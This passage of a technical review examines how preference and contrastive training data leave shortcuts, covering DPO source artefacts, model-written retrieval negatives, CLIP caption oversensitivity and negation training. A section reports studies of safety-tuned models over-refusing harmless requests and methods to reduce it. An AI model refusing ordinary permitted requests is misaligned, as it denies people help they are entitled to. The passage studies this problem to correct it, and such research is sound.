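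$$\text{Acc}_f = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl|\,p_{\text{chosen}} - p_{\text{rejected}}\,\bigr|,$$

where $p_{\text{chosen}}$ and $p_{\text{rejected}}$ are the shares of chosen and rejected outputs that have the feature.

If 80% of chosen outputs and 30% of rejected ones contain a list, and the outputs are written independently, guessing that the output with a list is the chosen one is right 75% of the time. Only the chosen output has a list in 56% of pairs (0.8 × 0.7). Both or neither has one in another 38%, and a coin toss is right in half of these, which adds 19%. For "not" in a dataset of pairs like the simplest Arden pair, the shares are 100% and 0%, so the guess is always right.

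The formula holds even without Curci and colleagues' assumption that the two outputs are independent. The share of pairs where only the chosen output has the feature, minus the share where only the rejected one does, always equals $p_{\text{chosen}} - p_{\text{rejected}}$. The formula therefore also covers negatives made by editing a positive. An edit copies most of the text, so most features are equally common in chosen and rejected outputs and don't help predict the label, but the few words that change may predict it perfectly.

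A model can also combine weak features into a more accurate prediction. If three independent features are each right 75% of the time, a majority vote among them is right 84% of the time.

### Why more pairs from the same sources don't help

The gap between the two shares comes from the sources, so collecting more data doesn't remove it. If one source model uses lists in 80% of its answers and the other in 30%, the expected gap is 50 percentage points whether the dataset has a thousand pairs or a million. More data only averages out chance differences between the sources.

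A dataset-wide average can hide a shortcut. Suppose the source of the chosen outputs uses lists in 90% of mathematics answers and 30% of programming answers, while the source of the rejected outputs uses them in 50% and 70%. With equal numbers of each kind of prompt, both sources average 60%, so the formula gives 50%, no better than chance. But the sources differ by 40 points within each subject, so a guess that takes the subject into account is right 70% of the time. A language model can make the same adjustment because its input includes the prompt.

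Drawing outputs from many sources weakens the shortcut if the outputs of a source with a given habit are chosen in some pairs and rejected in others. It doesn't remove features that correlate with quality across all the sources. If better models generally write longer answers, length will still predict the label.

### Pairs from one larger and one smaller model

Curci and colleagues tested this on a preference dataset built for OLMo 2 1B, a small open model. The original outputs came from many models, and a language-model judge chose between them. The researchers kept the prompts but replaced the outputs. In each new dataset, they used no judge. One larger model wrote all the chosen outputs, and one smaller model from the same family wrote all the rejected ones. The researchers trained for 1,000 steps in batches of 128 pairs, using a version of DPO that divides each output's log-probability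 by its length.

The table shows how often the chosen output was longer, the median difference in length, and the change in OLMo 2 1B's average score on four benchmarks after DPO. The average score before DPO was 38.75%.

| Source of the pairs | Chosen output longer | Median difference in characters | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many models and a judge | 55% | 64 | +4.80 |
| Qwen3 4B over 0.6B | 82% | 510 | +0.46 |
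| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | 81% | 524 | +0.67 |
| Gemma 2 27B over 9B | 87% | 723 | −0.53 |
| OLMo 2 7B over 1B | 48% | 0 | −0.88 |
| OLMo 2 32B over 1B | 44% | −8 | −0.44 |

The five single-pair datasets lowered the score by 0.14 points on average. Length can't be the whole explanation, because the two OLMo datasets have almost no length gap and still lowered the score.

Curci and colleagues then looked for other marks in answers to GSM8K, the school word problems. They trained a classifier to tell chosen from rejected answers using only eleven formatting features, such as bold text, bullet points and boxed answers. Its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random chosen answer above a random rejected one, was 83% for one of the OLMo pairs and 100% for another pair, which they included to show how extreme the bias can be. Guessing would give 50%. They report no figure for the original data,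 so it's unclear how much harder its chosen and rejected answers are to tell apart by format.

During training, the models also separated chosen from rejected outputs about 27% more often in the single-pair data, yet their benchmark scores hardly improved. A shortcut would have this effect. But some of the difference may come from inconsistency in the judge's choices, because inconsistent labels are harder to fit.

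These results don't prove that formatting caused the poor scores. Curci and colleagues didn't change the formatting and retrain, because they considered the relevant features too varied to list or control in such a broad dataset. The comparison with the original data also changes the number of sources and the use of a judge at the same time. The two outputs in each pair were written independently, so the effect may be much larger or smaller for minimal edits.

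Another test varied the number of sources without adding a judge. In the seven-source data, three of the larger models from the earlier pairs wrote the chosen outputs, and four smaller ones wrote the rejected outputs. For the nine-source data, Curci and colleagues sorted a partly new set of models into three tiers by benchmark score and always chose the output from the higher tier. The table shows the change in the average score on seven benchmarks.

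| Trained model | Single pairs (average) | Seven sources | Nine sources | Many sources and a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | +0.55 | +0.79 | +1.45 | +3.18 |
| Gemma-2-2B | +0.82 | +1.21 | +2.00 | +3.83 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | +0.15 | +0.11 | +0.54 | +2.64 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.14 | +0.49 | +0.06 | +0.52 |

Nine sources did better than single pairs for three of the four models, mostly because of large gains on IFEval, a test of instruction-following. Mistral-7B didn't benefit on average. Two of its five single-pair datasets (+0.53 and +0.80) also slightly outscored the judged data, contrary to the claim that single-pair data consistently does worse.

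The gains are partial, and the nine-source data still contains a strong cue. Sources in the top tier produced only chosen outputs and those in the bottom tier only rejected ones, so a model that could recognize the tiers would get every pair right. Having more sources makes the tiers harder to learn. The new sources may also differ more in quality than the old ones, which could explain some of the improvement.

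Marks of the source may also explain why DPO did harm in the CLAIR experiments when GPT-4-turbo wrote the chosen answers from scratch.

### The case for using a single pair

The method that Curci and colleagues criticize comes from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025). The hypothesis is that a model can improve by training on pairs of outputs no better than its own, as long as the chosen output is better than the rejected one. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen outputs alone would make the model worse or at best not help, since it would be copying weaker work.

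The main experiment started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, which averages 57.2 on eleven benchmarks. Qwen 2.5 3B, which averages 57.5, generated the chosen outputs, and Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which averages 45.8, generated the rejected ones. DPO on these two-source pairs raised the Tülu model's average to 63.4. DPO on the original Tülu 3 data, which used outputs from much larger models and GPT-4o as the judge, raised it to 63.0. For a second model, OLMo 2 7B, the average rose from 50.0 to 55.0 with the two-source pairs and to 54.8 with that model's own judged dataset.

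Reversing the labels is a useful control. DPO raised Llama-3.1-8B's average from 63.9 to 64.3 when the model's own answers were chosen over the 3B version's, and lowered it to 63.2 with the labels reversed. The direction of the preference therefore mattered, although both changes were small.

Geng and colleagues also had GPT-4o relabel their best two-source dataset. Its labels matched the size-based ones in 80.5% of pairs, so knowing which source wrote each answer would now predict the label 80.5% of the time instead of 100%. If learning source marks had been hurting the model much, relabeling should have raised its average score, but the average was slightly lower, at 62.9. GPT-4o may have introduced another bias. The model trained on its labels wrote answers about 200 characters longer on AlpacaEval 2, and Geng and colleagues point to the known preference of language-model judges for long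 answers.

Unlike Curci and colleagues, Geng and colleagues directly manipulated a single feature of style, the number of bold section headings in an answer. They trained Llama-3.2-3B, which averaged 5.9 headings per answer before training, on answers with known numbers of headings.

| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| Supervised, answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings chosen over 2 | 81.1 |
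| DPO, 2 headings chosen over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings chosen over 3 | 6.1 |

Geng and colleagues used DPO to train a model on pairs in which the chosen answer had three headings and the rejected one had two. The model then turned nearly every word into a heading. They treat the number of headings as a stand-in for quality and present this result as support for their hypothesis, since the model went far beyond the examples. The result is equally good evidence of the danger, since a difference of one heading, which nobody would call an error, ruined the format of the answers because the chosen answer always had the extra heading.

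The safety results suggest that a model can also learn unwanted differences between its sources. Qwen 2.5 3B is easier to jailbreak, or trick into breaking its rules with a cleverly worded prompt, than the 1.5B version. Training Tülu with the 3B model's outputs as the chosen responses lowered its average jailbreak resistance from 90.1 to 74.7. Training on the original Tülu 3 data also lowered it, to 79.1. Geng and colleagues suggest that the prompts shared by these datasets caused part of the decline, and that the difference between the two Qwen models added to it. The source difference isn't the only factor, because training on outputs from the Llama pair still lowered Tülu's resistance to 82.0, even though the larger Llama model resists jailbreaks better than the smaller one.

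Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple classifier that one can describe by a direction in space. The closer its direction is to the true one, the more accurate it is. Preferring the labels of teacher $c$ to those of a weaker teacher $r$ moves the student in the direction

$$\frac{\theta_c}{\lVert\theta_c\rVert} - \frac{\theta_r}{\lVert\theta_r\rVert}.$$

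This movement always has a component towards the true direction, because $c$ is closer to it than $r$ is. The rest of the movement comes from the teachers' errors. In a space with many dimensions, these errors are usually almost at right angles to the student's own, so they do little harm at first. In one example, the student is 80% accurate and the teachers are 70% and 60% accurate. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such teacher pairs can improve the student.

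But the improvement can be tiny, and it depends on stopping training in time. If all the errors in this example are exactly at right angles, the student's accuracy peaks at about 80.2%. With unlimited training, the student would point in the direction of the difference between the teachers, and its accuracy would fall to about 57%. DPO is less extreme because its weight fades as the margin grows. Still, the theory fits Curci and colleagues' observation that higher learning rates, which move the model further at each step, badly damaged models trained on single-pair data.

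The two groups trained different models and used different prompts, sources and versions of DPO, so their results don't directly contradict each other. The marks left by the sources also differed. In the best dataset of Geng and colleagues, the chosen outputs were shorter on average than the rejected ones (709 tokens against 777), perhaps because the smaller model sometimes repeated itself until it reached the length limit. Learning to avoid such repetition is also a shortcut, but a useful one. Curci and colleagues removed outputs that had reached the limit, and in their Qwen and Gemma pairs the chosen outputs were usually longer.

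Other results suggest that training on a single pair of models works only sometimes. Geng and colleagues tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models. The benefit generally grew with the quality gap until the gap reached about 0.55 on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Two pairings of very strong models, 72B over 32B and 72B over 14B, made the trained model worse, and both outputs became less likely during training. In *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026), training Qwen3-8B to prefer a 7B search model's outputs to those of the 3B version lowered its F1 score on MuSiQue, a question-answering benchmark, by 1.3 points. Size was also an unreliable label for reasoning. Among the pairs in which checking the answers could show which output was right, the larger model's output was right only about 66% of the time.

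### Decomposing the Delta

Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, studied what models learn from a quality gap in mathematical reasoning. They took every rejected solution from s1-3B and the chosen ones from six stronger models in turn. The trained model, Nemotron-8B, scored about the same in mathematics whichever model supplied the chosen solutions, but it improved at science and programming as that model got stronger.

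A language-model judge, GPT-OSS-120b, rated the solutions from 1 to 5 on five qualities. One was "step coherence", or whether each step follows from the last. The gap in step coherence between chosen and rejected solutions grew from 0.96 with the weakest chosen source to 2.08 with the strongest. Lee and colleagues conclude that wider quality gaps explain the gains in science and programming. But one model wrote all the rejected solutions, so everything distinctive about its style also predicted the label. They didn't measure how the difference in style varied between sources, and it may have grown along with the quality gap.

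A second experiment largely removes this problem, because both solutions in each pair came from the same model, Nemotron-4B. Lee and colleagues used the same 3,500 problems to build four datasets, which differed in whether the preferred and rejected solutions were correct: right over wrong, right over right, wrong over wrong, and wrong over right. Training on any of them, even wrong over right, raised Nemotron-8B's mathematics average from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%. Right over wrong raised it the most.

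Lee and colleagues infer that much of the training signal comes from the quality of the reasoning rather than the final answer. The experiment doesn't establish this, because they don't report whether the chosen solutions had better reasoning in all four datasets. If correct solutions usually have better reasoning, training on the reversed pairs should have done harm. It improved results anyway, which suggests that some of the gain has nothing to do with the labelled distinction. Some of it may also come from selecting the best-performing checkpoint in every run. A rise in benchmark scores after DPO is therefore weak evidence that the model learned what the labels were meant to convey.

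Lee and colleagues also ranked the pairs by the size of each quality gap. Training on the top 5,000 worked about as well as training on all 16,500. Ranking by step coherence was the most reliable method, but its effect is hard to separate from that of ranking by the solution's overall plan, because the two rankings shared 87% of their top 1,000 pairs.

### Recognizable negatives in document search

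The clearest damage from recognizable negatives appeared in retrieval. In *When Hard Negatives Hurt*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to find passages that answer a question. Each question had one right passage and fifteen hard negatives that the keyword formula BM25 had found in the collection. A language model then wrote three more after seeing the question and the right passage. The table shows scores out of 100 on four test sets. A higher score means that relevant passages appear nearer the top of the first ten results.

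| Negatives | MS MARCO (Chinese) | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found in the collection | 68.82 | 55.88 | 77.15 | 56.75 |
| Written by a language model | 0.00 | 6.82 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Both, simply mixed | 69.31 | 55.39 | 74.33 | 53.16 |
| Both, with CausalNeg (the repair) | 71.78 | 57.23 | 78.17 | 59.02 |

The retriever almost completely failed when trained with written negatives alone. The formula suggests why. Every positive came from the collection and every negative from a language model, so a feature that identified the language model's writing would predict the label perfectly. That feature is useless at search time, when every passage comes from the collection. In the mixed data, three written negatives among eighteen were enough to lower the score on three of the four test sets.

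To see how the written negatives differed, Zhang and colleagues turned all the texts into vectors with an existing embedding model and grouped nearby vectors into clusters. About 24% of the written negatives fell into clusters that contained nothing else, while no other kind of text formed clusters of its own. Passages in these clusters tended to give vague background or drift off topic. The better negatives changed a specific fact, such as a name or a date.

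The training measurements suggest that the retriever soon learned to recognize the rest too. At the start, each written negative had 1.34 times the weight of a found one in the InfoNCE loss. By the last checkpoint, the ratio had fallen below 0.005, although the found negatives remained difficult.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the written negatives were still pushing the model in a harmful direction by then, because their gradients were 1.42 times as large as those of the found negatives. This is hard to reconcile with their tiny weight, since a negative's push in InfoNCE is proportional to its weight. The gradient measurements may have left out the weights. The fall in scores shows that the written negatives did harm, but how is less certain.

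CausalNeg, the proposed fix, changes both how the negatives are written and how the model is trained. A language model first lists the requirements that make the right passage an answer to the question. It then writes a passage that breaks exactly one of them, for example by substituting a related name or changing the year. The prompt includes real passages from the collection so that the new passage matches their style. This reduced the share of model-written negatives that fell into clusters of their own from 24% to 3%.

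The change to the training makes the source harder to recognize from the similarity scores. For each question, a softmax turns the similarities between the question and all its negatives into shares. The new loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{InfoNCE}} + \lambda\left[-H + \left(P_{\text{written}} - \frac{n_{\text{written}}}{n_{\text{all}}}\right)^{2}\right].$$

$P_{\text{written}}$ is the combined share of the written negatives, and the squared term pushes it towards their proportion of the total, 3 out of 18. $H$ is the entropy of the shares among the written negatives, which is highest when those shares are equal. The added terms act only through the vectors of the written negatives and leave the question and the found negatives fixed.

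On TriviaQA, either change alone turned the drop in score from simple mixing into a small gain. The score was 56.75 with found negatives only, 57.61 with just the new way of writing passages, 57.11 with just the new training terms, and 59.02 with both. The improved passages were not enough on their own. When Zhang and colleagues trained only on them, the score was 34.58 on the Chinese test set and almost zero on Natural Questions and TriviaQA.

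## Why can a model come to reject every change of wording?

A minimally edited negative has few of the stylistic differences that separate one source from another, but the edit itself can become an artefact of how the data was built. If every positive keeps its original wording and every negative is an altered copy, whether a text was altered predicts its label perfectly. The model can then lower its loss by rejecting every altered text, without learning which alterations change the meaning.

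If every positive in a dataset follows the pattern "Arden is not a clinic in the region", and every negative is an edit of such a sentence, training can teach the model to prefer that pattern to any other wording, including the equally correct "Arden cannot be one of the region's clinics". This can happen even when every label is correct, although mislabelling a paraphrase as a negative would teach the same preference directly. Rewording some of the positives makes the pattern a less reliable sign of the right answer. Guessing from the pattern alone is right 75% of the time if half of the positives are reworded, and 50% of the time if all of them are.

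### Captions with the same meaning

The most direct measurements come from experiments on CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image. CLIP does not write text, so the results apply to generators only by analogy. Untuned CLIP often scores a wrong caption above a right one when the two differ by a word, and several groups have tried to correct this by training it on hard negatives.

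Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality*, suspected that training on hard negatives teaches the model to penalize any edit. They took 56,191 images that already had a correct caption and a hard negative from older benchmarks, and added a hard positive to each. This gave them 112,382 altered captions, half of them still correct. In the "replace" set, "cutting board next to pan" becomes "cutting board near pan" (correct) or "cutting board far from pan" (wrong). In the "swap" set, "the crouched cat and the open door" becomes "the open door and the crouched cat" (correct) or "the open cat and the crouched door" (wrong).

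An image passes the older test if the model scores the original caption above the wrong one. To pass the new test, the hard positive must also score above the wrong caption. The table gives the percentage of images that pass each test, for CLIP and seven versions of it tuned on hard negatives.

| Model | Replace, old test | Replace, new test | Swap, old test | Swap, new test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
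| CLIP, untuned | 61.6 | 46.8 | 60.5 | 49.6 |
| NegCLIP | 68.6 | 52.1 | 70.9 | 56.7 |
| CREPE-Swap | 63.5 | 50.4 | 70.6 | 56.7 |
| CREPE-Replace | 73.7 | 53.9 | 71.1 | 57.7 |
| SVLC | 76.6 | 44.5 | 72.4 | 61.6 |
| SVLC+Pos | 64.3 | 45.0 | 56.5 | 45.4 |
| DAC-LLM | 87.6 | 48.9 | 72.0 | 61.1 |
| DAC-SAM | 86.9 | 55.9 | 69.5 | 56.5 |
| Random scores | 50.0 | 33.3 | 50.0 | 33.3 |
| Humans | 97 | 97 | 100 | 100 |

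The human figures, which average about 99%, come from pairs of experts who ranked the captions for 100 images from each set. Untuned CLIP drops 14.9 percentage points on replacements and 10.9 on swaps, an average of 12.9. The paper gives the average in its abstract and the replacement figure in its introduction, writing both as percentages. DAC-LLM has the largest drop, 38.7 points on replacements.

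These drops need careful interpretation because the new test is harder for any model. A model that scored at random would lose 16.7 points, more than untuned CLIP does. Tuning on hard negatives usually didn't make the models worse on the new test, where five of the seven tuned models beat CLIP on replacements and six beat it on swaps. But most of the apparent progress disappears on the new test. On replacements, DAC-LLM's gain over CLIP was 26 points on the old test and 2.1 on the new one.

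The better evidence of oversensitivity is which correct caption the model ranks below the wrong one. DAC-LLM ranked only the hard positive below the wrong caption for 38.7% of the replacement images, and only the original for 1.4%. For untuned CLIP, the figures were 14.9% and 8.3%. DAC-LLM's average scores were 0.160 for original captions, 0.134 for wrong ones and 0.131 for hard positives, so on average it penalized harmless edits slightly more than harmful ones.

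Kamath and colleagues explain this as "perturbation detection". Every small edit in training turns a correct caption into a wrong one, so a model can achieve a low loss by checking whether a caption roughly fits the image and reads like an unedited one. They add that a model trained on one kind of edit also does this with other kinds, but the evidence for this is thin. On swap images, models tuned on replacements ranked the wrong caption between the two correct ones 23.2% of the time on average, barely above CLIP's 21.7%. On replacement images, models tuned on swaps did this less often than CLIP.

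### Training with hard positives

To correct this, Kamath and colleagues also trained on hard positives, which are captions reworded without changing their meaning. They used a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to reword 591,753 captions, for example by turning "worn stones" into "worn rocks". They then paired each original with its hard positive and one hard negative, which gave 1,775,259 captions in all. One part of the loss pushed the hard negative's score down, and another kept the hard positive's score close to the original's.

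In the table, "both right" is the percentage of images that pass the new test, and "split" is the percentage where only one of the two correct captions outscores the wrong one.

| Training | Replace, both right | Replace, split | Swap, both right | Swap, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8 | 23.2 | 49.6 | 21.7 |
| Hard negatives only | 55.7 | 21.0 | 60.5 | 25.1 |
| Hard positives only | 49.8 | 15.8 | 51.2 | 25.0 |
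| Both | 58.0 | 16.9 | 61.1 | 22.9 |
| Both, swap edits only | 51.6 | 18.6 | 61.9 | 21.2 |
| Both, replace edits only | 59.0 | 17.8 | 55.6 | 26.5 |

Adding hard positives to the training data raised accuracy on the new test modestly, by 2.3 points for replacements and 0.6 for swaps, but lowered accuracy on the old test for replacements from 73.9% to 69.0%. On swaps, the tuned model still scored the wrong caption between the two correct ones more often than untuned CLIP did. A model trained on hard positives alone made roughly the opposite error, treating edits as if they never matter, and was far less accurate than the model trained on both hard positives and hard negatives.

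The last two rows test whether tolerance of one kind of edit carries over to another. Kamath and colleagues conclude that it doesn't. The model trained only on swaps got 51.6% of the replacement images right, against 59.0% for the model trained on replacements. But the swap-only model had never seen replacement negatives, so some of that gap reflects wrong captions it hadn't learned to reject. Its split rate was also almost as low as the other model's (18.6% against 17.8%). The result in the opposite direction is clearer, since training on replacements left 26.5% of swap images split, more than before any tuning.

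Looser positives did not work as well. SVLC+Pos used the same negatives as SVLC and added free paraphrases of the captions as positives. Kamath and colleagues write that this increased oversensitivity, but their figures are mixed: the split rate fell from 39.9% to 29.8% on replacements and rose from 20.8% to 22.8% on swaps. With the paraphrases, the model did lose much of its ability to reject wrong captions, as its scores on the old test show.

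### Side effects of negation training

Models that turn sentences into vectors have a related weakness: they tend to place "I go to school" close to "I do not go to school". In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) trained one such model, MPNet, to separate such pairs. GPT-3.5 negated each of about 31,000 sentences in four ways and hedged it in two, as in "A yellow and black plane is reportedly flying in the clouds". The researchers used the negated versions as negatives and the hedged ones as positives. A hedge changes the meaning slightly, so the hedged versions are not strict hard positives, but the model should not treat them as reversals.

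Two more runs used only the new negations or only the new hedges and took the other half of each example from an existing dataset. The scores are averages out of 100, and "retrieval" is one of the general tests.

| New training data | Negation tests | Retrieval | All general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1 | 48.5 | 60.7 |
| Negations | 55.6 | 30.9 | 56.3 |
| Hedges | 30.0 | 48.8 | 61.0 |
| Both | 54.2 | 34.6 | 57.3 |

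Training on the negations alone cut the retrieval score by more than a third, and adding the hedges recovered only about a fifth of the loss. Retrieval depends on matching a question to a passage with different wording, so a model that rejects rewording would score badly. But a model would also score badly if training on short sentence pairs had made it forget some of its earlier training.

When a model trained with hard negatives gets worse at recognizing paraphrases, the hard negatives aren't always the cause. In *Principles of Concept Representation in Sentence Encoders*, Mohr, Dujany and colleagues (2026) trained a model on dictionary definitions with hard negatives. Its AUROC for telling correct definitions from negated ones rose from 0.470 to 0.980, while the share of noun-phrase paraphrases it found among its top ten results fell from 0.704 to 0.656. But the share also fell to 0.655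 in a version trained without hard negatives, so they can't have caused the drop.

Truong and colleagues also fine-tuned a generator, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on the same sentences. They used supervised training on yes-or-no questions about whether two sentences have opposite meanings, with no contrastive loss. The model's average on the negation tests rose from 66.9 to 77.2, but its score on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, fell from 75.4 to 67.1. Training on hedges alone also lowered the GSM8K score, to 71.0, and most of the new errors were miscalculations in correctly written equations. Narrow training is a more likely explanation for the drop than a learned tendency to reject changed wording.

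### Refusing harmless requests

A generator can often stick to one phrasing in its output, because one correct wording may be enough, but it has to handle whatever wording users choose for their prompts. Safety training data has the same kind of gap as the caption data if every request containing dangerous-sounding words is met with a refusal. In Kim and Kim (2026), *Refuse without Refusal*, a Llama-3.1-8B model trained on ordinary refusals declined to explain how to blow up either a house or a balloon.

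Most of this training is supervised and uses no rejected outputs, so it parallels contrastive fine-tuning but doesn't test it. The models here refuse too much, whereas refusals fell under DPO, where both outputs in most pairs were refusals.

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, trace the problem to similarity between prompts. When training raises the probability of a refusal for a harmful prompt $x$, the probability for another prompt $x'$ changes roughly in proportion to

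$$K(x', x),$$

a measure of how similarly the two prompts' scores respond to changes in the parameters. They computed it for harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes, and it was high from the start and stayed high throughout training. Ordinary safety training therefore raised both refusal rates together. With 20,000 general examples and 1,000 refusals, two larger models came to refuse over 90% of harmful prompts, and refusals of look-alikes passed 20%.

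Lu and colleagues use a contrastive method to address this. Before safety training, they add a stage that pushes the model's hidden states for 500 harmful prompts away from those for 250 harmless look-alikes. They report fewer needless refusals with little loss of safety. The 250 look-alikes come from XSTest, a set of safe prompts with risky wording that is also one of their five tests, so the other four tests are better evidence.

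Another approach gives the model a harmless version of each harmful prompt. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, had GPT-4o remove the harm from training prompts and keep the rest. For example, a request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one about retrieving documents from it legally. An uncensored Llama 3 model refused 3.6% of these harmless versions before safety training and all of them after training on refusals alone.

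They then trained the model on refusals together with harmless prompts and helpful answers, using either about 22,000 general examples or just 248 twins.

| Percentage of requests | Before | General examples | Twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless look-alikes refused (OR-Bench) | 16.8 | 99.9 | 59.2 |
| Ordinary requests refused (Koala) | 5.0 | 57.2 | 21.1 |
| School word problems refused (GSM8K) | 0.0 | 95.8 | 1.0 |
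| Harmful requests not refused (SORRY-Bench) | 85.7 | 1.4 | 8.0 |

The twins did far better with about a ninetieth of the data, but with some loss of safety. The comparison probably overstates their advantage, because the model trained on 22,000 ordinary examples was an unusually bad baseline. It refused 96% of school word problems, and Lu and colleagues saw nothing so extreme with a similar mixture. Refusals on all five harmless test sets also ended above their original level in this experiment, although Xue and colleagues write that the twins brought them below it. They detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", which misses refusals worded differently.

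In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation while still answering other political questions. In one run, training only on refusals raised the refusal rate for manipulative requests from 9.5% to 84.8%, but it also raised the rate for XSTest's safe prompts from 2% to 74%.

A second experiment used pairs of prompts on the same subject, one manipulative and one legitimate, and added about 5,000 of the legitimate ones to the training data. The loss for these prompts kept the model close to its original behaviour. On 1,539 new pairs, refusals of legitimate requests fell from 32.9% to 4.2%, while refusals of manipulative ones fell from 91.9% to 87.7%. The model therefore refused 443 fewer legitimate requests but answered 64 more manipulative ones. The merit of this trade-off depends on how much harm those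 64 answers could do. The same procedure generated the training and test pairs, although from different source prompts. The experiment also covered only one topic and used an automatic judge.

### The limits of coverage

Hard positives help a good deal when they match the test, but someone must anticipate which harmless changes will occur. Xue and colleagues tested this by making their twins less exact. When GPT-4o could drop one detail from each twin, the trained model refused 54.6% of the ordinary requests in Koala, up from 21.1%. When it could drop several, the figure was 60.3%, slightly worse than with general examples. Harmless prompts on roughly the right subject were therefore not enough. *FalseReject (2025)* uses a broader set of 16,000 harmless but alarming prompts in 44 categories, and reports fewer unnecessary refusals after training on them.

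The wording of refusals matters as well as coverage. Kim and Kim changed only the text of the refusals and added no harmless twins. A standard refusal opens with a stock apology and then gives a reason. They argue that because the same apology follows every harmful prompt, training ties it to surface cues that those prompts share. With standard refusals, Llama-3.1-8B answered 39% of XSTest's safe prompts. It answered 71% when the refusals gave only the reason, and 80% when that reason named the specific act requested. With these changes, it complied with at most 6% of the requests in two sets of harmful prompts, compared with 2% under standard refusals.

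There is also some evidence that training a model to tolerate one kind of edit can make it tolerate others. *reWordBench (2025)* describes reward models trained to give an answer and its paraphrase similar scores, by adding a penalty on the squared difference between the two scores. Paraphrases were the only alterations in the training, yet the models also became more robust to other kinds of change. Unlike CLIP's training, theirs included no near misses to reject, so they did not have to learn to ignore some small edits while penalizing others.

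## How can one test which distinction was learned, and build better pairs?

A model that has learned some logic and a model that has learned to prefer "not" can reach the same loss on the simplest Arden pairs. The table shows five tests, using the Arden data, on which the two models would behave differently.

| Test | With the Arden data |
|---|---|
| Partial-input classifier | Train a classifier to pick the chosen conclusion from surface features, or without the premises. |
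| Unfamiliar negatives | Score the model on wrong conclusions from another source, with a kind of error absent from training. |
| Matched hard positives | Compare "Arden cannot be one of the region's clinics" with a wrong conclusion that changes the wording just as much. |
| Free generation | Give the model the premises and let it write a conclusion. |
| Independent judge | Have people, or a checker that played no part in building the pairs, mark those conclusions. |

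### Classifiers that see too little

If a classifier can pick the right output without the information that makes it right, the data probably contain a shortcut. *SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applied this test to benchmarks on which CLIP chooses between the right caption for an image and a hard negative. It used two programs that never see the image, a grammar checker and Vera, which estimates how plausible a sentence is. On nine of ten benchmark tasks, picking the caption with the higher score from one of these programs beat the best of 17 CLIP models. The negatives came from simple rules for replacing, swapping or shuffling words, and many were nonsense, such as "The grass is eating the horse."

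For their own benchmark, Hsieh and colleagues had ChatGPT write fluent and plausible negatives, and people removed those that still described the image. A filter then measured how far the positive in each pair outscored the negative on plausibility and on grammar, and kept equal numbers of pairs with opposite gaps. For every pair whose positive is a little more plausible and much more grammatical, the benchmark has another whose negative leads by about the same amounts. On the 7,512 remaining examples, both programs pick the right caption about half the time.

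The filter guarantees that result, so the retest is no evidence about other shortcuts. People wrote the right captions and ChatGPT wrote the wrong ones, so a classifier trained to recognize ChatGPT's style might still do well. A classifier's failure rules out only the features it was able to use. If it succeeds, a shortcut was available, but the trained model may not have used it. Some success can also be legitimate, because a conclusion that contradicts itself is wrong whatever the premises are.

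### Negatives from another source

Hsieh and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP on one type of rule-made negative at a time. The table shows how many points each version gained over a CLIP model fine-tuned without hard negatives. The "add" negatives insert a false detail into the caption.

| Test negatives | Trained on replacements | Trained on swaps | Trained on negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-made, replace | +17.5 | +5.8 | +0.2 |
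| Rule-made, swap | +21.2 | +25.7 | +0.1 |
| Rule-made, negate | +23.9 | +16.4 | +38.4 |
| ChatGPT, replace | +3.5 | +0.8 | +0.2 |
| ChatGPT, swap | +4.1 | +5.4 | −0.5 |
| ChatGPT, add | +4.6 | +1.0 | +0.3 |

The model trained on negations scored 99.5% on negated captions but barely improved on anything else. It had probably learned to reject captions containing "no" or "not", the reverse of the Arden shortcut. Testing the model on any other type of error reveals this, even if the same kind of program generated the errors.

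It is harder to tell what the model trained on replacements learned. It gained more than 20 points on swaps and negations it had never seen, but only about 4 points with ChatGPT's negatives. Much of the larger gain therefore probably came from spotting odd or ungrammatical sentences. A test that changed only the type of error would have made this look like real generalization, so the test should also change the source of the negatives.

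The remaining 4 points may reflect a better grasp of the captions, but they could also come from a shortcut that both sources share. The gains may also be smaller partly because the baseline model already did better on ChatGPT's negatives (85% against 77% for replacements). But the best tuned models still scored 9 to 23 points below people, so there was room to improve.

Contrast sets apply a similar idea to individual test examples. Researchers make a small change to an example that also changes its correct label, then check whether the model's answer changes too. Petrov (2025), in *From Superficial Patterns to Semantic Understanding*, tested ELECTRA-small, a classifier with 14 million parameters, this way on an entailment dataset. The model scored 89.8% on the standard test and 74.9% on a contrast set. After Petrov fine-tuned it on a fifth of the 14,363 altered examples, its accuracy on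 the rest rose to 90.7%, while its standard test score hardly changed (89.3%).

Petrov concludes that the model came to rely less on superficial patterns. However, the same program generated the training and test examples, so the model may have learned patterns specific to that program's output, as CLIP apparently did with negation. The error analysis covers only 20 mistakes, too few to settle this. Some labels also look doubtful. One example treats "Some people are hiking on a forest trail" as contradicting a premise about a rocky mountain trail, although a mountain trail can run through a forest.

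A stricter way to score a contrast set is to give credit only when the model labels both the original and the altered version correctly. A model that ignores the alteration never gets credit, because it gives both versions the same label when their correct labels differ.

### Hard positives as a control

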